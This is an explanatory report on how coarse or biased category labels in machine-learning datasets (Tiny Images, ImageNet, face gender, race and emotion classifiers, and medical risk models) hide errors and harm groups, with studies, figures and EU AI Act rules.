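Like ImageNet, the collection described in Torralba, Fergus and Freeman's *80 million tiny images* took its categories from WordNet. It held 79,302,017 pictures, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and loosely labelled with one of 75,062 nouns. The researchers did not have people check the labels, so the search engines' mistakes stayed in, along with the insults among WordNet's nouns.

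In 2020 Prabhu and Birhane examined the labels in the 80 Million Tiny Images data set and found racial slurs among them. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under one such slur, and others under "rape suspect" and "child molester". At the end of June 2020 the three creators withdrew the collection and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet. They added that the collection was too large, and its images too small, to inspect reliably by hand.

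By then the contents of Tiny Images had already spread. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small collections that researchers use to test new methods, took their pictures from it but have far fewer labels. Tencent's ML-Images, a separate collection that also used WordNet, still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had flagged, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy". Prabhu and Birhane called this pattern the WordNet effect. Each team avoided having to write a category scheme, but would have had to repeat the review that ImageNet's team carried out a decade late.

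### ImageNet in 2026

Several versions of ImageNet remain in circulation. When Luccioni and Crawford published their survey in March 2024, the official website offered the full collection only in a filtered version with 19,167 categories, but file-sharing sites such as Academic Torrents still carried older copies. Models trained on the unfiltered release also remain in use. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the 1,000-category subset, and EVA-02 was the most accurate. All seven EVA-02 models in the 2024 survey had been trained on the unfiltered release.

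Most researchers still use the 2012 labels for the 1,000-category subset. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained people relabel all 50,000 of its validation images, which researchers use to score models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. An earlier study by the same group, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues' *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), relabelled 625 of the categories and found that about 5% of images had no correct label.

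Another third of the images show more than one of the listed categories. A photograph of a desk might contain a mouse, a keyboard and a phone, but the competition's rules allowed only one label. Volkov and colleagues found that this label usually came from the search query that had fetched the picture, whether or not it named the most prominent object. Some categories also overlap completely, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", so a model can be marked wrong for choosing one when the label is the other.

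Correcting some of the wrong labels required specialist knowledge. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly the same, and the team identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Other labels exposed questions the definitions left open, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team had planned to write its rules before applying them, but had to keep revising them as new cases appeared.

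The new labels raised the scores of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, by 5 to 6 percentage points. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, probably because they had learned the old labelling habits along with the categories. Volkov and colleagues rewrote many definitions but kept the 1,000 categories. The new scores are still not directly comparable with older ones, because a model now gets credit for naming any of the categories present in a picture. The team therefore also tested models on cropped images that each contain a single labelled object.

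## Faces sorted by gender, race and emotion, 2018–2026

ImageNet got its categories for people along with the rest of a dictionary, whereas companies that sell face-analysis services chose theirs deliberately and have much shorter lists. A developer sends one of these services a photograph and receives a value for each attribute, such as gender, age or emotion. The value for gender is nearly always "male" or "female".

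*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes four steps in classifying a face by gender. The system finds the face and crops the photograph around it, evens out the size, angle and lighting, and extracts features such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. A classifier trained on labelled faces then uses those features to assign a gender. The usual training collections label every face as one of two genders, so the classifier has no examples of anything else.

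Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish sex (bodily features such as chromosomes and hormones), gender (how people identify) and gender expression (how they present themselves, for instance through hair and make-up). A photograph of a face shows some of a person's gender expression and some features that correlate with sex. A gender label based on a photograph therefore has poor construct validity. More training photographs would not fix this, because two people can look alike and have different genders.

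### How researchers defined gender

For *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes read 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Keyes checked each for three assumptions: that there are exactly two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that physical features reveal it.

Fifty-five of the papers (94.8%) treated gender as binary, and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. The third assumption appeared in 82.1% of the papers that were mainly about gender, but only 40% of those that used gender to test a more general method. Most of the exceptions did not discuss the matter. One team found a photograph labelled female that did not fit its expectations and wrote, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!"

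The figure for binary gender is the most reliable, because a reader can usually check it against a dataset's labels. The figure for unchangeable gender depends more on Keyes's judgement. For example, that count includes a paper that listed gender, age and race as "biological traits".

Keyes also read 12 papers that used gender recognition as a tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned any limits to the technology's model of gender. One team did compare the output of Face++, a Chinese service, with how Twitter users described themselves. The software returned "female" for 82% of the 2,433 users who used words like "mother" or "girl", and "male" for 86% of the 2,033 who used words like "father" or "guy". This test could detect when the software confused the two labels, but not whether a label was missing.

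Researchers had proposed using the technology to guard toilets and changing rooms by alerting staff when someone of the "wrong" gender entered. Others imagined billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women. Most commercial applications were still prototypes in 2018, but Keyes expected them to influence design well beyond the software. An architect who installs gender-checking doors has a reason not to add a room open to everyone, because the doors would be useless there.

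Keyes argued that mistakes in gender classification fall mainly on transgender people, who already have similar trouble with identity documents and medical systems. At a guarded toilet, a mistake could also lead to a confrontation with security staff or the police. Keyes was replying to the possible defence that every classifier makes mistakes and that transgender people are a small part of the population.

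### Error rates of commercial services

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services. Eight returned a gender, each using only two values. Clarifai called the attribute "gender appearance" and its values "masculine" and "feminine", which is closer to what a photograph can show.

Some services also returned a confidence score. Kairos gave two scores that added up to 1, so evidence against "male" counted as evidence for "female". Clarifai gave one photograph of a young woman beside a statue scores of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A developer who kept only the higher-scoring label would not know that the two were nearly tied.

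The same companies also sold image labelling, which describes everything in a picture. Each label had its own yes-or-no test, so the scores did not have to add up to 1. Clarifai gave the photograph with the statue the labels "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904), as well as "child" and "adult". Making the genders mutually exclusive was therefore a design choice, but the image labels still came from a binary vocabulary. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found a binary vocabulary in more recent image-labelling models too, and reported that the label "sexy" went only to people whom the gender classifier had called female.

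Scheuerman and colleagues tested the accuracy of gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 public Instagram photographs. They collected 350 clear pictures of single faces for each of seven hashtags that people had used for their own gender.

| Hashtag | Correct, worst service | Correct, best service | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 95.1% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
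| #man | 95.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 70.5% |

For the other three hashtags, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, the researchers set accuracy at 0% without measuring it, because neither available answer, "male" or "female", could be correct. One agender person had posted a picture of themselves in a T-shirt that read "not cis", meaning that the wearer's gender differs from the one assigned at birth. Three services returned "male" for this picture and Amazon returned "female".

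The errors on trans men have a different cause from those on non-binary people, because the classifiers did have a correct label for trans men, "male". They failed to choose it for about three trans men in ten. Scheuerman and colleagues suspected that the training photographs, which they could not inspect, included few or no trans people.

The hashtags are an imperfect measure. Some men tagged #man may be trans, and many posts carried more than one of the hashtags. People who post selfies under #transman may also differ from trans men in general. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the 27-percentage-point gap between #man and #transman.

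The best-known earlier audit could not have found this gap because it too used only two genders. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' services on 1,270 faces, which they also divided by skin type, something the companies had neglected. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

### Google and Microsoft withdraw gender labels

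Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service in February 2020, as The Next Web reported in *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* said the reason was that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. The new label is correct for everyone but less specific, so developers can no longer use the service to count men and women, even roughly.

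Microsoft went further in June 2022, when its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company feared that others would use these attributes to stereotype people or deny them services. It kept them for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. Blind users may want the impressions that sighted people form at a glance, even though those impressions can be wrong.

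Amazon still offers the labels male and female for faces. AWS's *Gender*, a manual page from the company's cloud division, warns developers not to use them to determine anyone's gender identity, since a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labeled female. Amazon recommends the feature for statistics about groups, such as the percentage of women among a platform's users, and advises against using it for decisions about a person's rights or access to services.

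Group statistics can be wrong too, because the errors do not cancel out. In Scheuerman and colleagues' test, Amazon's classifier labeled 134 of the 350 trans men female and 33 of the 350 trans women male, so it would have reported this evenly split group as 64% female. Trans people are a much smaller part of most groups, and the classifier may have improved since 2019. But a report with only male and female columns still cannot record non-binary users as non-binary.

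Amazon has a longer list of gender values for celebrities. AWS's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, gives four possible values for a celebrity's known gender: male, female, nonbinary and unlisted. The service looks up the value by the celebrity's ID number instead of inferring it from the face.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a system that guesses a user's gender but lets the user correct it. This could work in an app, where the user sees the result, but it would not help someone walking past a billboard who does not know that a classifier has labeled them. Quaresmini and Zanotti also accept that some people reject all gender labels, so no answer would be right for them.

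### Airport body scanners

The Transportation Security Administration's guidance page *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* describes how officers at American airports chose the gender category for body scans. As a traveller stepped into the scanner, an officer pressed a button for male or female, depending on how the traveller presented. The software then marked any part of the body that needed a further check, which could mean a pat-down.

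The software used different standards for male and female bodies. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018), the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock explains that the scanner flagged Costanza-Chock's groin when the officer pressed "female" and would probably flag the chest if the officer pressed "male". An officer could follow the procedure correctly and still cause a false alarm, because neither button matched the traveller's body.

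In March 2022 the agency announced that it would replace the software. According to TSA (2022), Congress had provided $18.6 million to develop, test and install the update, and officers would meanwhile use less invasive checks for some travellers whose scans raised an alarm in a sensitive area. According to the guidance page, the update would be installed nationwide by the end of June 2023 and would halve the number of false alarms. On that schedule, the buttons should have disappeared from American airports by now. The change suggests that the scanners never needed the category to find hidden objects, and that using it had caused extra false alarms for all travellers, including those who fit one of the two buttons.

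### Four datasets with the same racial labels

Scheuerman and colleagues found that the large American companies left race out of their face services, while Clarifai, Kairos and several foreign companies included it. Researchers also label faces by race, often to find out whether a system works worse for some groups. In both cases, someone has to decide the race of each face, usually by looking at it.

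Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether faces are assigned to racial categories consistently across datasets. They used four datasets from fairness research: FairFace, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW). All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, though the names vary. FairFace also has a Southeast Asian category, which Khan and Fu merged with East Asian.

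They trained one classifier on each dataset, using the same type of network and 80% of the faces. They expected each classifier to learn whatever rules the people who labelled its dataset had followed. They then tested each classifier on the remaining 20% and on the other three datasets.

| Training dataset | Faces | Different people | Accuracy on own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
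|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 0.809 | 0.765 |

Guessing at random among four equally common labels would give 0.25, so the datasets clearly have much in common in how they label race. But every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on its own. The score of the classifier trained on BFW dropped the most, probably because its training data included only 800 people. Its score on BFW may also be inflated, since BFW has about 25 photographs of each person and the test photographs may show people who were also in the training data.

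FairFace's small drop may partly reflect the easier faces in the other datasets. Every classifier trained on another dataset had its lowest accuracy on FairFace's faces, between 0.641 and 0.748. The FairFace classifier scored higher on RFW (0.870) than on FairFace's own faces.

### Which faces the classifiers disagreed about

Khan and Fu next ignored the official labels and asked how often the four classifiers agreed with each other. They used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

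κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each face, the four classifiers form six pairs. If three of them answer "White" and one answers "South Asian", three of the six pairs agree, so the agreement for that face is 0.5. The observed agreement is the average over all faces. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label. If there are four labels and each makes up a quarter of the answers, chance agreement is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. An observed agreement of 0.80 would then give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.73. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

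Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Kappa varied widely between datasets. For White faces, it was 0.44 in FairFace but 0.75 in LAOFIW, about the same as for Black faces there (0.76).

BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers' disagreements were random. The classifiers disagreed repeatedly about certain people and hardly ever about others. Disagreements caused by lighting or camera angle should have been spread thinly over many people.

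To see who these individuals might be, Khan and Fu gathered photographs of people from eight ethnic groups by hand. They used lists of athletes and politicians, festival pictures and the work of travel photographers.

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
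| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The Balochi live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, where it is least clear what a "South Asian" appearance means. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets encode stereotypes. On this view, agreement about Black faces was high because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so a collection with many American photographs would include people who look like Gambians and few who look like Ethiopians.

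The scores for the eight groups fit this explanation but do not prove it. Each group had 27 to 49 hand-picked photographs, so a few unusual faces or a photographer's taste could shift a score considerably. The scores are also useful only for comparison with each other. If chance agreement were calculated from one group's answers alone, a group that nearly always received the same label would score close to 0, because chance agreement would be almost as high as observed agreement. The 0.96 for Koreans must therefore have been calculated with a broader estimate of chance.

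### Conflicting rules or different photographs

Two classifiers can disagree about a face because their datasets follow different rules, or because one of them was trained on no similar faces. Khan and Fu designed another experiment to separate these explanations. They split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part and measured how well the three agreed about faces from the other datasets. Each classifier had only a third as many training faces, so if a shortage of faces caused the disagreements, these three should have disagreed more than the four classifiers trained on whole datasets.

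Classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed with each other more, on average, than the four classifiers each trained on a different full dataset. On FairFace's faces, for example, the average kappas were 0.596 and 0.549, and on LAOFIW's faces they were 0.776 and 0.709. The exception was the three classifiers trained on LAOFIW, the smallest dataset, which agreed with each other less than the four did. Khan and Fu took the overall result as evidence that the datasets contain conflicting rules.

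The experiment makes it unlikely that size alone explains the disagreement, but differences between the pictures could still explain it. FairFace, BFW and RFW each took their pictures from a different older collection, whereas three parts of one dataset share the same kinds of people, cameras and poses as well as the same labelling rules. Any of these could make classifiers trained on those parts agree. A direct test would have the people who labelled one dataset relabel the faces in another.

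Either explanation is a problem for anyone measuring fairness. A company that closes the accuracy gap for "South Asian" faces on one dataset may still have a gap on another. A dataset with equal numbers of the four labels may also lack variety within each one. For example, a quarter of its faces could be Black without any being Ethiopian. Coarse race codes in hospital records also obscure differences within groups.

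### Whether to replace, keep or refine racial categories

Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argued in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019) for replacing racial categories. Officials and scientists have repeatedly changed these categories and used them to stigmatise people. Benthall and Haynes worried that building them into software, even to make it fairer, would make them seem like facts of nature. They proposed using an algorithm to find patterns of segregation in the data, such as who lives near whom, and having developers then reduce unequal treatment between the resulting groups.

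Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues replied to this kind of proposal in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They agreed that race is a social creation, but pointed out that people still suffer discrimination because of how others perceive their race. A developer who drops the category can no longer measure that discrimination. They wanted researchers to recognise that race has several dimensions, including how people identify and how others see them, and to justify the one they use.

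FairFace, by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, is an example of a third approach, improving the list. It adds Middle Eastern, Latino and Southeast Asian to the usual four categories, which gives some people a label they did not have before. Each of the seven categories has roughly the same number of faces. Khan and Fu object that no list of single labels can represent people of mixed race, and that dividing the world by country instead would bring in borders that have little to do with appearance. They also point out that racial categories differ from place to place. Someone considered Black in the US may not be considered Black in Brazil, yet the standard list is partly based on the US census.

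The right choice depends on what the test is for. To study whether shop guards or landlords treat people differently by race, a researcher needs to know what race those people appear to be, and disagreement between observers is part of what is being studied. To test whether a camera works on dark skin, it is better to record skin tone, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, because neither "Black" nor "South Asian" specifies it. Benthall and Haynes's method requires information about where people live or whom they know, which a collection of cropped faces does not contain. None of these approaches justifies letting software assign a race to a stranger and treating the result as that person's identity.

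### Seven expressions and the feelings behind them

JAFFE, a laboratory dataset that Lyons and two colleagues published in 1998, shows how many assumptions about emotion a short list of labels can contain. The dataset has 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, each posing happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face.

A developer who trains an emotion classifier on these seven labels assumes that they cover the emotions worth detecting, that a face shows only one of them at a time, and that people who feel an emotion look like people who were asked to pose it. The dataset cannot support the last assumption, because each label records what a woman was trying to show, and nobody measured what she felt. A developer who uses the classifier on other people also assumes that men, or Brazilians, show emotions as these ten women did.

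Besides the seven labels, Lyons's team had collected ratings from sixty Japanese viewers of how strongly each photograph expressed each of the six emotions. A face could therefore be rated as mostly surprised and slightly afraid. Developers who used only the seven labels discarded this information.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science reviewed the evidence on how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they also make that face at other times. Adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. That is more often than chance, but a system that detected anger by looking for scowls would miss most of it. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have an upset stomach.

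An example with invented numbers shows why the second problem matters. Suppose workers are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when not. They then spend 1.5% of their time scowling while angry and 4.75% scowling while not angry. Even if the software recognised scowls perfectly, only 24% of them would come from an angry worker.

Barrett and colleagues also found a flaw in many of the experiments that seemed to show that people everywhere read faces alike. Participants had often chosen from a short list of emotion words, and they agreed much less when they could describe a face in their own words. The short lists had therefore produced some of the agreement that researchers later used to justify sorting faces into a fixed set of labels.

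Other researchers think faces carry more information than this suggests. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to find 16 expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Across regions, the expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks displays. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. However, the network had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so it measured how faces looked to them. A pattern across millions of videos is also weak evidence of what one person in one video is feeling.

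Amazon's list of emotions resembles JAFFE's. ITPro's *Amazon claims AWS Rekognition can now detect fear* reports that the company added fear to the seven emotions the service already returned: happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted, calm and confused. "Calm" takes the place of JAFFE's neutral face. The current list in AWS's *Emotion* also includes "unknown", which allows a result that names no emotion. The same page warns that the result does not determine a person's internal state, since someone with a sad face may be pretending. Yet the labels name feelings rather than visible expressions such as "smiling", so a label like "happy" makes the inference that AWS tells developers to avoid.

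Microsoft raised similar objections when it retired emotion recognition in 2022. It cited the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions" and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across regions and groups of people.

### What European law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include the weak scientific basis of such systems and the power that employers and schools have over people.

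The ban depends on the setting. The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that a call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but that the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The Act also has its own category scheme. It counts happiness, shame and amusement as emotions but pain and fatigue as physical states, so a camera that detects when a lorry driver is tired is outside the ban. Detecting a smile is not emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer a feeling. Amazon tells customers in its manual not to use its emotion labels in ways that violate the Act, but leaves them to work out which uses those are.

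A second ban, in force since the same date, covers biometric categorisation. It prohibits systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so researchers can still build collections like FairFace to test for bias. Some sorting of biometric data by the police is also exempt.

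Gender is not on that list, so a classifier that returns only "male" or "female" remains legal. It probably falls into the Act's high-risk class, which includes biometric categorisation by protected characteristics and any emotion recognition that the Act does not ban. Providers of high-risk systems will have to document their data, manage risks and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the main rule for a shop that sorts its customers by gender or mood is that it must tell them it uses such a system. This duty has applied to all organisations using these systems since 2 August 2026, with exceptions for some law enforcement. The notice does not have to list the labels the system can assign, so a non-binary customer may learn that a camera is classifying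 faces but not that "male" and "female" are the only options.

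## Differences that coarse labels hide in medicine, 2019–2026

Suppose a program looks for a disease on X-rays. Of the patients with the disease, 90% have an easy form that the program detects 95% of the time, and 10% have a hard form that it detects 40% of the time. Its overall detection rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%. If it missed every hard case, the rate would still be 85.5%. At a hospital where half the patients with the disease had the hard form, the same program would detect only 67.5% of cases.

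A coarse label such as "disease present" covers subclasses that nobody has marked, so it hides when a model does much worse on some of them than on others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification.

### Collapsed lungs and broken hips

Their most serious example is a model for detecting a collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

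The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Drains were visible in 80% of the test images showing a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The model did best on patients with drains, the usual treatment, whose doctors had already found the problem. The label "collapsed lung" was correct for patients with and without drains, but a hospital that bought the model because of its 0.87 score would have overestimated how well it finds new cases, which can be fatal if untreated.

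A model for detecting hip fractures had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. These percentages imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

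On the bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model's AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware but 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

### Three ways to find hidden subclasses

The most direct method is to complete the label scheme. Experts list the subclasses that matter and label the test images with them, which is how researchers found the hip-fracture gap. The much larger training set can keep its coarse labels. However, the method covers only the subclasses the experts thought to list. A radiologist listing types of collapsed lung might leave out drains, because a drain is a treatment, not a type of disease. New treatments and new diseases also make old lists incomplete.

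Another method is to review the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This takes less labour, and nobody has to guess the subclasses beforehand. But the reviewer must notice what the errors have in common, which is hard when a subclass is rare. The hip model missed only about four subtle fractures, too few to stand out as a pattern.

Software can also search for subclasses by clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images that produced similar values in the network's last internal layer into two to five clusters, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lung, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% in the high-error cluster.

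Clustering failed to reveal degenerative disease or hardware as distinct subclasses in the bone and joint X-rays, despite the large gap between their AUCs. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, and hardware made up 29% and 26%. Clustering helps only if the network's internal representations separate the subclasses. Even then, a person has to examine each cluster to work out what its images share.

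### Race categories in an emergency department

Coarse racial labels hide differences in medical records as well as in face datasets. American hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among the Indian patients. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, examined whether such categories also hide differences in how well risk scores work.

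The researchers used data from 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to one emergency department in Boston. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 granular groups within four coarse ones: Asian, Black, White and Hispanic/Latino. About 80% of patients chose only a broad category, and the researchers treated these patients as separate granular groups.

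The study tested five risk scores. Two were simple formulas that hospitals already use, based on age and vital signs. The other three were statistical models trained on the hospital's own data, each to predict one outcome: admission, death or need for intensive care, or return within 72 hours. The study calculated four performance measures for each trained model, giving 12 combinations of outcome and measure. It then compared how much performance varied between the four coarse groups with the average variation among the granular groups inside each one.

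The variation inside the coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations, and sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier results, which could have inflated this figure, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the coarse groups cut down to a similar size. The variation inside the groups was still larger in the same 9.

Much of this variation arises because outcomes are more common in some groups than in others. Brazilian patients, for example, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of their admissions and raised fewer false alarms. AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, differed significantly for at least one granular group in only 6 of the 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, whereas the false alarm rate did so in all 12. The models therefore ranked patients more evenly than the headline result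 suggests, but a hospital that uses one cut-off score for everyone will miss more cases in some groups than in others.

Nurses give each arrival an urgency score from 1 to 5. In three of the four coarse groups, the link between this score and the risk of death or intensive care also differed between granular groups. Admission is partly a doctor's decision, so it can differ between groups for reasons other than illness, as can health costs used as a stand-in for need.

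### What finer groups cost

Finer categories leave fewer patients in each. The smallest group, Cuban patients, included 250 people, who made 779 visits. If 3% of those visits led to a return within 72 hours, as in the whole department, there would be about 23 returns to test the model on. If the model caught half of them, chance could move the measured share of returns caught by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

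More groups also mean more comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. Movva and colleagues looked for diagnoses that were unusually common in a granular group, comparing 5,755 codes across 26 groups, or 149,630 pairs. To limit false positives, they accepted only results that chance would produce about once in three million tries. This makes the differences they report more trustworthy, but real differences in small groups can easily miss that threshold.

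Small groups raise a privacy problem too, because a rare diagnosis in a group of 250 people could identify someone. The researchers therefore omitted from their published lists any code that occurred fewer than ten times in a granular group. Their figures come from a single hospital, and Brazilian or Korean patients in another city may have different illnesses and incomes. The researchers recommend that hospitals record and release granular race data where possible.

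### Patients whose recorded race changes

Dividing patients more finely helps only if the records are reliable. In *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024) studied patients who visited an emergency department at least twice within the same Michigan hospital or health system between December 2018 and November 2021. The recorded race or ethnicity changed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children.

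The changes were far more common in some categories than in others. The study's figures imply that about 38% of adults first recorded as multiracial later had a different entry, compared with less than 1% of those first recorded as White. Among children first recorded as "other", about 22% changed. The study could not establish whether patients had described themselves differently or staff had guessed when filling in the form. It also missed any conflicts between different health systems' records.

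English family doctors' records show a similar pattern. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* covers 19.6 million patients with a recorded ethnicity, of whom 3.1% had another entry that conflicted with their latest one. The share was 1.1% among patients last recorded as White and 32.2% among those last recorded as Mixed. Many in the Mixed group had also been recorded as White.

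An average error rate of 2% or 3% is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among people whom a single category fits worst. In an audit that compares "multiracial" patients with everyone else, who counts as multiracial may depend on which visit the software reads. Misclassifying patients also tends to make two groups look more alike than they are, so a real gap in accuracy can appear smaller.

### What a network keeps after training on coarse labels

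A network may still represent a distinction that its output cannot show. If it does, developers can recover the subclass by clustering or by adding a few new labels; otherwise, they have to re-examine the images.

Yang and colleagues also tested a collection of 100 classes that its creators had grouped sensibly into 20 broader ones. A network trained on the 20 broad labels still separated buses and trains from bicycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. When they assigned the same 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the network kept the classes much further apart. In their test on arbitrary pairs of classes, two network designs preserved the original classes, but an older one, VGG, did not.

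Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, explain such losses with the example of cats and dogs. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on a common feature, such as ear shape, and then fails on an unusual picture, such as a close-up of fur. If the labels also name the breed, the network has to learn the rarer features that distinguish breeds, and these help when the ears are not visible. Hong and colleagues proved, for a simplified network and artificial data, that training on two broad labels leaves a substantial error rate on hard images after any practical amount of training, while training on subclass labels makes the error small.

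Yang and colleagues proved that a simple network trained on coarse labels does represent the subclasses separately. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' proof, but the assumptions differ. In Yang and colleagues' data, the subclasses under one label have nothing in common, so the network must learn to recognise each of them to get the label right. In Hong and colleagues' data, the subclasses share a feature that is enough to get the label right. A network is therefore likely to keep a difference that it needs for the coarse task, and may lose one that it doesn't need. Medical subclasses often have a lot in common, since doctors had a reason to give them the same name.

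*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments on real photographs. The researchers trained networks on the full ImageNet collection, replacing each label with a more general one from higher in the WordNet hierarchy. They then trained each network further on the standard 1,000 categories and measured its accuracy on them.

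| Number of labels in the first stage | Final accuracy on 1,000 categories |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on the smaller 1,000-category collection scored 77.91%. It outperformed a network that was first trained on about ten times as many pictures with only 38 labels, then trained further on finer labels. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any particular distinction survived, but it suggests that the effects of coarse labels can persist through later training on finer ones.

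Hong and colleagues studied photographs of plants and animals sorted into 11 broad groups. They found that finer biological labels reduced errors at first, but increased them when the labels became too fine. With extremely fine labels, a network can learn trivial differences between individual pictures. Splitting the groups at random gave the worst results, so the extra labels have to correspond to real differences.

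### Recovering subclasses and training on them

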